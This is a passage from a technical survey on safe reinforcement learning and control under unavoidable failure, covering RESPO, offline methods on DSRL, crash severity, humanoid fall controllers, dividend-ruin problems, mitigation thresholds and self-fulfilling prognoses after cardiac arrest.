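When outcomes depend on chance, RESPO changes gradually from one objective to the other. It gives reward a weight of 1−p, where p is its estimate of the safest policy's risk of breaking the limit. Each unit of discounted violation then counts as much as

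λ + p/(1−p)

units of reward, where λ is again a weight that the method learns. The second term is 1 when p is 0.5 and 99 when p is 0.99.

Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on six simulated tasks, including a robot that must press the right buttons among moving obstacles and a drone that flies in a circle. They compared it with seven other methods designed for safety. RESPO generally earned the highest reward, with few or no violations. In the button task, one of the other methods, by Yu and colleagues, earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations.

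Another test used a version of RESPO that kept the estimate of p but replaced the discounted sum with the largest violation, and total violations became very high. This is the most direct comparison of the two measures, but both were judged by total violations, which RESPO is designed to reduce. The discounted sum might have compared less favourably on peak violations.

### Learning the two objectives from recorded data

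*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a two-part objective to an agent that must learn only from recorded runs. Its method, FISOR, first estimates which states are viable. It then trains a policy to increase reward in those states and reduce violations in the others, while staying close to the recorded actions. FISOR learns its value estimates separately from the policy, so errors in one are less likely to destabilise the other.

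Zheng and colleagues first write the objective for unviable states with the discounted sum, but then replace it with the largest value of the constraint function, which makes viable states easier to recognise. The discounted sum is exactly zero in every viable state, and a neural network hardly ever outputs exactly zero. The largest constraint value can be negative in these states, so a small error need not change the classification. However, minimising the largest value is worse at getting the agent out of an unviable state.

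*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) keeps this objective but uses a faster kind of policy. Its method, FOCAL, generates 16 possible actions, discards those it predicts will lead to a violation, and takes the one with the highest expected reward. If none is left, it takes the action with the lowest predicted violation. FOCAL ran 1,000 steps of a walking task in 1.4 seconds, compared with about 18 for FISOR.

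Both teams used DSRL, a benchmark of recorded runs. The table gives the averages that Keswani and colleagues report for the benchmark's three groups of tasks, from three training runs per task. A return of 0 matches the worst recorded run and a return of 1 matches the best. A cost of 1 is the permitted limit.

| Tasks | Imitating the data: return, cost | FISOR: return, cost | FOCAL: return, cost |
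|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9) | 0.49, 7.67 | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.47, 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | 0.72, 10.58 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.54, 0.17 |
| MetaDrive, simulated driving (9) | 0.40, 3.21 | 0.36, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.70 |

Of the eight methods compared, only FISOR and FOCAL stayed within the limit on all 26 tasks. But the limit is a total cost of 10 per episode for the first group and 5 for the others, so an average of 0.39 times the limit in the first group still means a cost of about 3.9 per episode. The benchmark's requirement is much weaker than the methods' aim of no violations.

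The recorded data say only whether a violation occurred, so Keswani and colleagues give each state a value of −1 if there is no violation and 25 if there is one. All violations are then equally large. If one is unavoidable k steps from now, the exact solution of their discounted equation is

V_h = −1 + 26γ^k

An agent that minimises this number postpones the violation as long as it can, even if an earlier one would be over sooner. Once it is in violation, every action has a value of 25, so leaving is no better than staying under this objective. The agent may still leave because the recorded runs usually did, or because errors in the network happen to favour the right action. Zheng and colleagues show agents in a small navigation task leaving the unviable region first and then heading for the goal, but we can't tell from this how much of the behaviour comes from the objective.

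### When the agent misjudges which objective applies

If an agent wrongly classifies a viable state as unviable, it gives up reward it could have earned safely. The opposite error is more dangerous, because the agent then pursues reward when it should be limiting the damage.

Keswani and colleagues measured both errors by checking whether a violation followed later in the episode. On three tasks, FOCAL classified the chosen action as safe in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation. On those three tasks and two others, it classified the action as unsafe in 9% to 32% of the steps with no later violation.

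The second range is better evidence of misclassification. If the agent stayed safe until the end of the episode, the action evidently did not make a violation unavoidable within that time. The first range may include violations caused by a later mistake, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the rates also reflect the agent's later actions.

One likely source of excessive caution is the way the method learns V_h. An agent that only has recorded data can't safely assume anything about untried actions, so the method looks for a value near the lowest among the recorded ones. It does this with a weighted average that, at their setting, gives values below the average nine times the weight of values above it. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state are safe, with a value of −1, and half lead to a violation, with a value of 25. The result is

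0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 25 = 1.6

This is positive, so the state counts as unviable even though half the recorded actions are safe. With these two values, a state counts as viable only if at least about 74% of the recorded actions are safe.

A value smaller than 25 would reduce this error, but it would also shorten the warning because of the discount. With γ = 0.99, the agent can recognise an unavoidable violation up to 324 steps ahead if the value is 25, but only 68 steps ahead if it is 1.

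FOCAL's choice among 16 actions could also increase the risk. If each unsafe action independently had a 10% chance of passing the check, at least one of 16 unsafe actions would pass 81% of the time, and the agent might choose it for its high reward. This effect did not dominate in the tests. On two walking and hopping tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 64 reduced the cost from 0.50 to 0.31 on one and from 0.40 to zero on the other.

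An agent that learns by acting can correct some of its errors. Ganai and colleagues explain that if RESPO wrongly treats a viable state as unviable, it minimises violations there, finds it can avoid them altogether, and corrects the estimate. If it wrongly treats an unviable state as viable, it runs into a violation and learns from that. FISOR and FOCAL get no such feedback, because they collect no new data.

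The correction depends on how quickly RESPO updates its estimate of p. If it updates too quickly, the estimate reflects how often the current policy fails, which may be much more often than the safest policy would. If it updates too slowly, the weight on violations can become very large before the estimate is accurate. In the tests, both errors made the agent overcautious and reduced its reward.

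Discounting affects this estimate too. RESPO multiplies p by γ for each step before the violation, so with γ = 0.99 a certain violation 100 steps away is estimated as a 37% risk. The agent still gives considerable weight to reward in a state from which it can't avoid a violation.

### Slack variables and ranked constraints

A model-predictive controller with softened constraints can work without a separate estimate of viability. Its slack variables measure how far the plan may exceed each limit. If the penalty on them is exact, they become positive only when no plan meets the constraints. The controller therefore switches objectives as part of its planning, but it only accounts for what happens within its planning horizon.

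The controller minimises the total violation if the engineer gives each step its own slack variable and makes the penalty proportional to their sum, but it minimises the largest violation if all steps share one variable. The shared variable has the same weakness as the maximum in the fishery, because once one step is 5° too warm, all the others can be 5° too warm without increasing the penalty.

Squaring the violations favours several small ones over a single large one. One step at 5° too warm gives a sum of 5 and a sum of squares of 25, while three steps at 2° too warm give 6 and 12. But a squared penalty alone is not exact, because it is almost flat near zero. If each degree above the limit saves energy worth 3 and the penalty is 100 times the square of the excess, the best plan is 0.015° too warm even when it could meet the limit.

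The planning horizon has a similar effect to the discount factor. Over a horizon of N steps, a permanent violation of 1 adds up to N, so a controller that minimises the sum will accept a single violation of 3 to end it only if N is greater than 3.

When several constraints conflict, the engineer can rank them instead of choosing weights. The controller first finds the smallest possible violation of the most important constraint. It then minimises the next violation without increasing the first, and so on down the ranking, and optimises performance last. The engineer therefore doesn't have to decide arbitrarily how much excess temperature is as bad as a given excess pressure. But if pressure ranks higher, the controller will allow any amount of excess temperature to avoid the slightest excess pressure. It may also have to solve a separate optimisation problem for each rank.

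In their survey of the field, Ganai and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which the system must not violate, from soft ones, which it may violate only to give priority to hard ones. They had earlier tested RESPO on a problem with both kinds, in which two simulated drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. The most important constraint was not to hit a wall, the second was to keep more than 0.5 m apart, and the third, a soft constraint, was to stay within 0.8 m of each other so that they could communicate.

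With RESPO, the drones never hit a wall and almost always kept the minimum distance. They broke the soft constraint in the middle of the flight, when one drone had to wait while the other went through, and met it again by the end. The comparison methods let drones hit the wall and broke the distance limits many times.

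## What should be optimised when failure is final?

When failure is final, an agent in an unviable state has no safe state to return to. Its policies can still differ in how much harm the failure does, how soon it happens, and what the agent gains beforehand. Sometimes one policy is best on all three criteria, but when the criteria conflict, somebody has to decide which matters most.

### A hedge and a wall

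Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 20 m from the wall. It needs 25 m to stop, so it can't avoid the crash. With full braking at 8 m/s², it reaches the wall at a speed of

√(v² − 2ad) = √(400 − 320) ≈ 8.9 m/s

Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so braking cuts the energy of the impact to a fifth. It also delays the crash by about 0.4 seconds.

Now suppose a thick hedge stands beside the road, 10 m ahead, and the driver can steer into it while braking. (This ignores the grip that steering uses up.) The hedge gives way and stops the car over 4 m, while the rigid wall stops it within the half metre by which its front crumples. The average deceleration in the impact is the square of the impact speed divided by twice the stopping distance.

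| Braking into | Time to impact | Impact speed | Average deceleration in the impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 0.6 s | 15.5 m/s | 30 m/s² |
| Wall | 1.4 s | 8.9 m/s | 80 m/s² |

A driver who must crash into either a wall or a hedge can delay the crash by choosing the wall or stop more gently by choosing the hedge. An agent that receives the same penalty for every crash, discounted over time, chooses the wall because the penalty then comes later. An agent that minimises impact speed also chooses the wall, but impact speed is a good guide to harm only when the objects the car could hit are similar.

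### Measuring the severity of a crash

The usual measure of severity is delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the collision. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) calls it the best measure available without sophisticated crash-test equipment, and notes that one can estimate it in advance from the conservation of momentum. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) gives a rule by Joksch for the probability that a collision between two vehicles is fatal, with delta-v in metres per second:

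P ≈ (Δv/31.74)⁴

For a delta-v of 20 m/s this gives an estimated risk of death of about 16%, and for 8.9 m/s about 0.6%, so cutting the speed by 55% cuts the risk by 96%. The rule is only a rough guide for a car that hits a wall, but it shows why braking is worthwhile even when it can't prevent the crash.

Delta-v leaves out how quickly the speed changes, so the hedge scores worse than the wall. This omission may matter less in ordinary crashes. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) reports that two other measures, one based on acceleration and one on how fast an occupant hits the interior, do not predict injuries significantly better than delta-v.

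Other models estimate severity in more detail. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) assigns different severities to different collision configurations, fast enough for a planner to use while driving. *RACP* (2024) computes a severity between 0 and 1 from the vehicles' masses, their speeds and the angle between them. One purpose is to choose the least damaging plan when a collision is inevitable.

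When a collision is possible but not certain, a planner has to weigh its severity against its probability. *Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) compares a path with a 40% chance of a collision of 10% severity to one with a 30% chance of a collision of 20% severity. The expected severity is 4% for the first and 6% for the second, so the path with the higher chance of collision does less harm on average. In an unviable state, every path has a 100% chance of collision, so the planner can compare paths by severity alone.

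Tests of driving systems can include such states. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts obstacles into the paths of learned driving models. It counts a collision as unavoidable if braking at up to 8 m/s² along the original path can't prevent it, so it ignores escapes by swerving. When the obstacle was half a second ahead, 22% of the cases in one test set and 28% in the other were unavoidable by this rule, and none were at longer distances. A score that only counts collisions is the same for a model that brakes hard in these cases and one that doesn't brake at all.

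### Who bears the harm?

In a collision between two vehicles, the lighter one changes speed more. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), each vehicle's change in speed (delta-v) is the closing speed multiplied by the other vehicle's share of their total mass. If a 1,000 kg car and a 3,000 kg van collide at a closing speed of 20 m/s, the car's speed changes by 15 m/s and the van's by 5 m/s. Joksch's rule gives a risk of death of about 5% for the car's occupants and 0.06% for the van's. A planner in the van that counted only the risk to its own passengers would give little weight to avoiding the car.

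*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) compares three objectives for an automated car in 683 simulated traffic scenarios. The car minimised the risk to itself, the risk to others, or the average of the two, where risk is expected collision severity, while also trying to make progress. At one junction, the car turned left ahead of the other traffic when it considered only its own risk, but let a vehicle pass first under the other two objectives.

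The average objective raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with the selfish objective, and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The objective that considered only the other road users led to the highest total risk, because it put so much risk on the car itself. The other vehicles in the simulations did not react to the car, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how well those vehicles could predict its movements. The scenarios also involved ordinary traffic, so the results don't show how the objectives would differ once a crash is certain.

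Adding up everyone's risk is only one possible rule. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) combines five principles, including minimising total risk and giving priority to the worst-off. These two can conflict. If one manoeuvre exposes two people to risks of 1% and 9%, and another exposes both to 6%, the first has the lower total risk, but the second is better for the person at greatest risk.

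### At rest when the collision happens

One way to limit harm is to guarantee only that the vehicle will be at rest if a collision happens, which is the idea behind "braking" inevitable collision states. Fraichard calls this guarantee "passive motion safety" and defends it with the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing".

A vehicle with a limited view can meet the standard, and if every moving object met it, there would be no collisions, since two objects at rest can't collide.

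However, the standard limits only the harm that comes from the vehicle's own motion. If the van hits the car at 20 m/s while the car is stationary, the car's speed changes by 15 m/s. If the car is driving away from the van at 10 m/s, its speed changes by only 7.5 m/s. The first collision complies with passive motion safety and the second violates it, although the second is gentler for both vehicles.

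Stopping can even cause a humanoid robot to fail. Many machines stay safely stopped without power or computation, but a standing humanoid has to keep balancing. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that an abrupt stop may disturb the robot more than its balance controller can correct, making it fall.

### Falling with less damage

Early controllers for falling robots used motions designed by engineers. In 2002, Fujiwara and colleagues presented one called ukemi, after the Japanese martial-arts technique of falling safely. To reduce the impact, later controllers planned which parts of the body should touch the ground. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *SafeFall* that most of this work used small robots or simulations. Larger robots hit the ground with more energy and have hands too delicate to break a fall.

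SafeFall uses two neural networks. One monitors the robot and, when it predicts a fall, hands control to the other, which has learned to fall with little damage. That network's training penalised contact forces with a weight of 1,000 for vulnerable parts such as the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for parts such as the torso and thighs. It also penalised excessive loads on the joints.

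Meng and colleagues tested it in over 5,000 simulated falls of the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 m tall that weighs 35 kg. They compared it with the normal walking controller, a fixed standing posture, and damping, in which the joints resist movement but have no target posture.

| Controller during the fall | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Contact with protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
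| Walking controller | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Fixed posture | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Damping | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

The abstract reports reductions of 68.3% in contact force and 78.4% in joint torque. These come from simulation and are relative to the walking controller, which does worst. Relative to damping, they are about 59% and 57%.

On a real G1, Meng and colleagues measured impulse, which is force multiplied by the time for which it acts. With SafeFall, the peak impulse over 100 milliseconds was 22.1% lower than with damping. This is a much smaller reduction than the simulated one in force, but the two results are compatible because a good fall lowers the force by spreading the same impulse over a longer time. Apart from the effect of its weight, a 35 kg robot that hits the ground at 3 m/s needs an impulse of about 105 N·s to stop.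 The average force is 5,250 N if it stops in 20 milliseconds, but about 1,300 N if it stops in 80. The real-robot test supports the claim that SafeFall softens falls, but doesn't confirm how much it reduces the force. The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground.

A controller that is good at preventing falls can make an unavoidable fall worse. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lyu and Wang, 2025) reports that, in simulation, a walking controller caused higher contact forces than holding a fixed posture, and switching off the motors was worse still.

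The paper's own learned policy had the lowest contact forces, but an earlier attempt shows how easily a designer can choose the wrong objective. When the robot was rewarded for bracing with its arms, it pushed them straight against the ground, which would probably have broken the joints of a real robot.

A robot trained only on falls may treat any slight loss of balance as a fall. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) expected this problem in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, where they wanted one policy to prevent falls, soften them and get up again. They started from five recordings of people falling and getting up, so they added examples in which the robot recovers its balance before it reaches the ground.

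Designers also have to decide which damage matters most. *Robot Crash Course* (Strauch, Müller and colleagues, 2025) weights each body part according to where earlier falls had damaged the robot, and weights the head only four times as heavily as the legs. The policy also aims for a final pose that the user selects, for appearance or to make getting up easier, and the designer sets how much harder a landing to accept to reach it. The robot fell without damage in real-world tests, but the researchers didn't measure the forces.

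If a robot loses power in mid-flip, it can no longer carry out any policy. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) tests protective materials in this situation and combines them with learned falling motions for cases where the robot can still move.

### Putting off a fall that is certain to come

On rough ground, every walker may be in an unviable state from its first step. *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (2020) models a walker on ground whose slope changes randomly at each step, following a normal distribution. Because this noise is unbounded, every walker eventually falls with probability 1, whether its controller keeps it upright for ten steps or a million.

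In 2009, Katie Byl and Russ Tedrake described such walking as metastable, a term from physics for a condition that lasts a long time but not forever. *Stochastic stability analysis of legged locomotion using unscented transformation* (2022) explains that it is wrong to call these walkers unstable, since they can keep going for long periods. Byl and Tedrake compared them by their mean first passage time, the average number of steps before a fall.

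To compute it, one divides the walker's possible states into a finite number and finds the probability of each transition. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) does this for learned controllers, with the fall as a state that the walker never leaves. If P(i, j) is the probability of going from state i to state j in one step, the mean number of steps from state i is

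m(i) = 1 + Σ P(i, j) m(j)

where the sum runs over all states except the fall. Suppose a steady walker has a 1% chance of stumbling at each step, and after a stumble it is equally likely to recover or fall. Then

m(steady) = 1 + 0.99 m(steady) + 0.01 m(stumbling)

m(stumbling) = 1 + 0.5 m(steady)

Starting from the steady state, the walker takes a mean of 202 steps before failure. If it recovers from 90% of its stumbles, the mean rises to 1,010 steps, although it stumbles just as often per step. Real models have many more states, but the calculation is the same. For comparison, *How to run on rough terrains* (2018) gives a mean of 9.6 steps for a simulated runner that doesn't adjust its motion to the ground.

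Mean survival time can hide large differences in risk. A controller that has a 10% chance of lasting 10,000 steps and otherwise falls at the first step has a mean of about 1,001 steps, so it ranks above one that always lasts 900. Kirk's ranking, which compares the chance of surviving the first step before anything else, would reverse the order.

Mean time to failure also doesn't measure what the agent accomplishes before it fails. A delivery robot might last longest by standing still and delivering nothing.

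### Gaining the most before the end

Time before failure can instead be valued only for what it yields. In 1957, Bruno de Finetti asked how an insurance company should pay dividends to its owners. *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem* (2008) states the objective as maximising the expected sum of discounted dividends paid until the company is ruined. Each payment reduces the reserve that protects the company from later losses.

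*Convexity of ruin probability and optimal dividend strategies* (2011) describes de Finetti's model, in which a company's reserve rises or falls by 1 in each period. A barrier strategy is optimal. The company keeps reserves up to a certain level and pays out everything above it.

Suppose a company's reserve rises by 1 with probability 60% and falls by 1 with probability 40% at each step, and reaching zero means ruin. If the company has a reserve of 9 and never pays a dividend, the probability that it is ever ruined is (0.4/0.6)⁹, or about 2.6%, but its owners receive nothing.

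With a barrier at 9, ruin is certain, because the reserve can never grow large enough to survive nine losses in a row. The owners' objective made ruin certain. The company did not start in an unviable state, since it could have chosen to pay no dividends.

The level of the barrier depends on how much the owners value later payments and on what ruin costs them. The table gives the best barrier for three sets of preferences and the average time to ruin for a company that starts at its barrier.

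| Discount factor per period | Penalty for ruin | Best barrier | Average time to ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 periods |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 41 periods |
| 0.99 | 0 | 9 | 517 periods |

At a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 10 for ruin has the same effect as a reward of 1 for every period the company survives. A single total can therefore include gain, harm and delay, but somebody still has to choose the weights. *Optimal dividend payment under time of ruin constraint* (2014) adds a weight on survival to limit how early ruin may come. Under the paper's conditions, every sufficiently high dividend barrier is optimal for some value of that weight.

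In more realistic models, where losses can differ in size, the barrier strategy is not always optimal. *De Finetti's control problem with Parisian ruin for spectrally negative Lévy processes* (2019) cites a condition on the distribution of large losses under which the strategy remains optimal, even with a penalty for ruin.

The basic objective also leaves out who bears the loss. An insurer's owners receive the dividends, but if the insurer fails, its customers may lose the cover they paid for. The owners have a reason to consider that loss only if something like a penalty passes it on to them.

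### Which should come first?

All three aims can conflict in the example of the damaged drone over the sea. Suppose it could immediately come down gently for a boat to recover, hover with its usual 1% risk of crashing per minute, or fly a survey that sends back one useful picture a minute but carries a 5% risk of crashing per minute.

| Choice | Damage | Average time until the end | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
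| Come down at once | Slight | None | None |
| Hover | Total loss | 100 minutes | None |
| Survey | Total loss | 20 minutes | About 20 |

The dynamics determine these numbers, but not which column matters most. The drone should come down at once if avoiding damage matters most, hover if time does, and fly the survey if gain does. If the drone can no longer come down gently, both remaining choices end in a total loss, so the order of time and gain matters even when damage comes first.

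The case for minimising harm first is strongest when the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, as in a road crash, and when it long outlasts any gain. But a drone that followed this rule strictly would give up any number of pictures to avoid one more scratch.

Prioritising delay makes sense if it gives others time to get out of the way, or if help that the model leaves out might arrive. But more time is not always a benefit. For example, some patients in the sepsis records asked for their treatment to stop.

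A policy can reasonably put gain first when all possible endings are about equally bad and extra time has no value in itself. For example, a probe that will burn up in a planet's atmosphere whatever it does can reasonably aim to send back as much data as possible.

Kirk argues that survival has to come before performance because failure ends the process, so any value assigned to what follows is the designer's addition. He therefore requires that the ranking of strategies stay the same when the values assigned to failed runs change. But this condition prevents the ranking from reflecting how much harm a failure does, so the car's driver could not prefer the hedge to the wall because the crash is gentler. Putting survival first would also mean that the insurer never pays a dividend, because every payment increases the risk of ruin.

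Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, control humanoid robots during flips by ranking three options. The robot completes the flip if a network predicts it can do so without falling. Otherwise it abandons the flip and tries to land on its feet or, if that looks too risky, falls in a way that protects its head and hands. They tested several versions on a simulated G1 with random disturbances.

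| Policy | Flips completed | Falls | Head hits the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always try to complete the flip | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Flip, or land on its feet | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Flip, or fall protectively | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| All three, in order | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% |

They also trained a single network on a weighted sum of the rewards for flipping and the penalties for damage. With the best of eight weights, the robot's head still hit the ground in 24.0% of runs. This may be because one network has difficulty learning both skills, rather than because a weighted sum is the wrong objective. When they tested the full ranking on a real robot of another type, the selected behaviour achieved its aim in 15 of 18 trials.

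The robot ranks staying upright above falling softly, yet it fell far more often with the full ranking of three behaviours than when it always tried to land on its feet. This is because, under the full ranking, it attempts a landing only if the predicted chance of staying on its feet for the next second is above 87%, and otherwise falls deliberately. Compared with always attempting a landing, this led to about 19 more falls but about three fewer blows to the head in every 100 runs.

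## When should an agent act as if failure were certain?

An agent rarely knows for certain that its state is unviable, so it has to decide at what probability to stop trying to avoid failure and start limiting the damage. The flipping robot of Ju and colleagues may give up on a landing that would probably have succeeded, which can be sensible because a failed landing does more damage than a protective fall.

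Even a proof that failure is unavoidable leaves some doubt, because it holds only for the actions, equations and assumptions in the model. Suppose a program proves that a state is unviable, but there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important, and half of such omissions would allow the agent to avoid failure. The probability that the state is unviable is then 97.5%.

### A switching rule

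A car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from the wall, and the driver doesn't know whether the road is icy. On a dry road the car can stop in 25 m. On ice it brakes at only 4 m/s² and needs 50 m. The driver can also steer into the hedge beside the road, which does 4 units of damage whatever the road is like. Braking towards the wall does no damage on a dry road and 10 units on ice.

Let p be the probability that the state is unviable, which here is the probability of ice. Let M be the cost of mitigation and H the cost of a failed attempt at avoidance. Mitigation costs M in any case, while continued avoidance costs pH on average. The driver should therefore switch to the hedge when pH > M, or

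p > M/H

With M = 4 and H = 10, the threshold is 40%. The driver should choose the hedge whenever the chance of ice is above 40%, even if the road is more likely to be dry.

The rule also lets one work backwards from a threshold to the relative harms it implies. The robot falls on purpose when its predicted risk of falling is at least 13%, which makes sense if an uncontrolled fall is about 7.7 times as bad as a protective one.

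The less mitigation achieves, the higher the threshold. If hitting the hedge did 9.9 units of damage, the threshold would be 99%, and a driver who was 97.5% sure of ice should still brake rather than steer into the hedge. An agent that can reduce the damage only slightly should therefore keep trying to avoid failure, even after a proof that it will fail.

Often the same action is best whether or not failure is certain. If there is no hedge, for example, full braking is both the best way to avoid the crash and the best way to soften it, so the driver should brake fully at any value of p.

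### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that avoidance always works from a viable state, but a driver may brake too late or skid. If an attempt from a viable state fails with probability q, the total risk of failure is p + (1−p)q, and the threshold becomes

p > (M/H − q)/(1 − q)

With q = 10%, the threshold drops from 40% to 33%. With q above 40%, the driver should take the hedge even if the road is certainly dry. The decision depends on how likely this driver's attempt is to fail, which can be high even when a better driver could stop in time.

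The agent may also be able to learn more before it decides. Suppose the chance of ice is 50%, and a sensor can detect it in time for the driver to choose either option. Steering into the hedge at once gives a loss of 4, and braking gives an average loss of 5. Waiting for the sensor reduces the average loss to 2, because the driver needs the hedge only half the time. The information is worth up to 2 units. It would be worth 2.4 at the threshold of 40%, where the two options are equally good, but only 0.4 if the chance of ice were 90%.

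However, waiting can increase the damage done by mitigation. If the delay raised the damage of hitting the hedge from 4 to 9, waiting would cause an average damage of 4.5, so the driver should steer into the hedge at once.

### Waiting until a collision is inevitable

A last-resort emergency brake activates only when it classifies a collision as inevitable, which amounts to a collision-probability threshold close to 100%. This limits false activations but leaves less distance to stop. At 20 m/s, a car needs 25 m to stop but can still swerve 1 m to the side of an obstacle from about 10 m away, so a last-resort brake does nothing between 25 m and 10 m from the obstacle. If it then brakes fully, the car still hits the obstacle at about 15.5 m/s.

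The delay matters even more on a motorcycle. Savino and colleagues note that motorcycle brakes typically take at least 0.3 seconds to reach full deceleration, and the longest warning in their simulated crashes was 0.33 seconds. Their system also brakes only if the rider isn't already braking and the motorcycle leans by less than 10°. They also suggest using inevitability to trigger airbags, which seems a better use because an airbag needs only enough time to inflate.

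Savino and colleagues also report that automatic emergency braking has reduced the number of car crashes. A system that waited until a collision was inevitable could make the crash milder but not prevent it, so the systems that reduced crashes must have braked earlier.

There is good reason to act earlier, because an emergency brake is a backup for a driver. The relevant probability is therefore that the driver won't escape, which can be high even when an escape exists. Braking was delayed to leave room for a swerve, but according to the case reports, the rider made no attempt to avoid the collision in most of the ten motorcycle crashes.

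If an unnecessary activation does a hundredth as much harm as a crash, and braking would still prevent the crash, an automatic brake should activate as soon as the risk of a crash exceeds 1%. On a motorcycle the threshold should probably be higher, because sudden braking can unbalance a rider who isn't expecting it.

### When a prognosis confirms itself

A driver who steers into the hedge never finds out whether the car could have stopped. In medicine, the same problem can distort the evidence for later decisions. Many patients remain in a coma after resuscitation from cardiac arrest. As in the sepsis records, doctors who expect no meaningful recovery may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then appears to confirm the prognosis.

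Suppose 100 patients have a bad test result, and 20 of them would recover with continued treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment from 90 of the 100, chosen without regard to who would recover, and all 90 die. Of the other ten, two recover. In the records, 98% of patients with this result died, although only 80% would have died if all had been treated. A doctor who relies on these records and withdraws treatment when the chance of recovery is below 5% would keep withdrawing it because of deaths that earlier withdrawals caused.

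Several studies have linked withdrawing life-sustaining therapy because of a poor expected neurological outcome to deaths that might have been avoided, according to *Preliminary Prognostication for Good Neurological Outcomes in the Early Stage*. Guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours after the heart restarts before making a neurological prognosis, but doctors often decide sooner. *Prevalence, reasons, and timing of decisions to withhold/withdraw life-sustaining therapy* covers 510 decisions to withhold or withdraw therapy from patients connected to a heart-lung machine during resuscitation. The expected neurological outcome was the reason in 58.8% of cases. Half of the decisions came within two days, and the timing did not differ by reason.

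Doctors also limit treatment when the prognosis is unclear. In the study *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early in about a third of the patients with an indeterminate prognosis. Almost all deaths from brain injury in the study followed withdrawal of care.

One way to reduce the bias is to study patients whose treatment continued. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients from eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after 72 hours and had no treatment withdrawn in the first four weeks. After a year, 33 of them had a good outcome, which ranged from no symptoms to moderate disability. The other 68 were more severely disabled or had died.

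Single tests were sometimes wrong, especially early on. Within the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well lacked normal pupil and corneal reflexes. By the end of the second week, only 1 of 33 lacked them. No patient with two or more unfavourable results within 14 days had a good outcome.

These results support waiting and combining tests, but finding no false positives doesn't rule out a substantial error rate. Even if all 33 patients with a good outcome had undergone at least two tests, a true false positive rate of almost 9% would still have a 5% chance of producing no errors.

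Excluding patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn early also changes the sample, so one can't conclude that a third of the excluded patients would have recovered. Goetze and colleagues compared 39 of them with the patients they followed. The excluded patients' test results were at least as bad as those of the patients with poor outcomes. This suggests that most had poor prospects, but the comparison relies on the kinds of tests whose accuracy is in question. Doctors and families also knew the results, and could still withdraw treatment after four weeks. Goetze and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out a self-fulfilling prophecy.

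Adding a waiting period to the switching rule gives doctors more information, but it also means several more days of intensive care. The protocol in *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* sets such a period for STEPCARE, a clinical trial. During the first 72 hours, doctors in the trial should not withdraw treatment solely because of a poor neurological prognosis, though they may do so for other reasons, such as the patient's own wishes.

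### Doing one's best without a guarantee

The switching rule needs a probability, but sometimes an agent knows only what might happen, not how likely each outcome is. If no strategy succeeds in every possible case, a program that searches only for guaranteed success returns no strategy. In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin propose that the agent should then use a strategy that no other strategy dominates.

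One strategy strictly dominates another if it succeeds in every case where the other does, and in at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it. Suppose the cave the plane is in has two exits, and the pilot doesn't know which, if any, is open.

| Plan | Only the left exit is open | Only the right exit is open | Both are blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle until the fuel runs out | Crashes | Crashes | Crashes |
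| Fly left | Escapes | Crashes | Crashes |
| Fly right | Crashes | Escapes | Crashes |
| Look into both, then choose | Escapes | Escapes | Crashes |

No plan works in every case. Looking first dominates all the others, so it is the only best-effort plan in the table. If the pilot can't look, flying left and flying right are both best-effort, but circling still isn't.

Aminof and colleagues show that a best-effort strategy always exists. They divide situations into winning ones, where the agent can guarantee success, losing ones, where success is impossible whatever the environment does, and pending ones, where success depends on the environment. A best-effort strategy guarantees success in every winning situation it reaches and keeps success possible in every pending one. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) points out that the strategy therefore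 adapts if the environment turns out to be helpful. In a losing situation every strategy fails, so the agent needs some measure of damage, delay or gain to choose between them.

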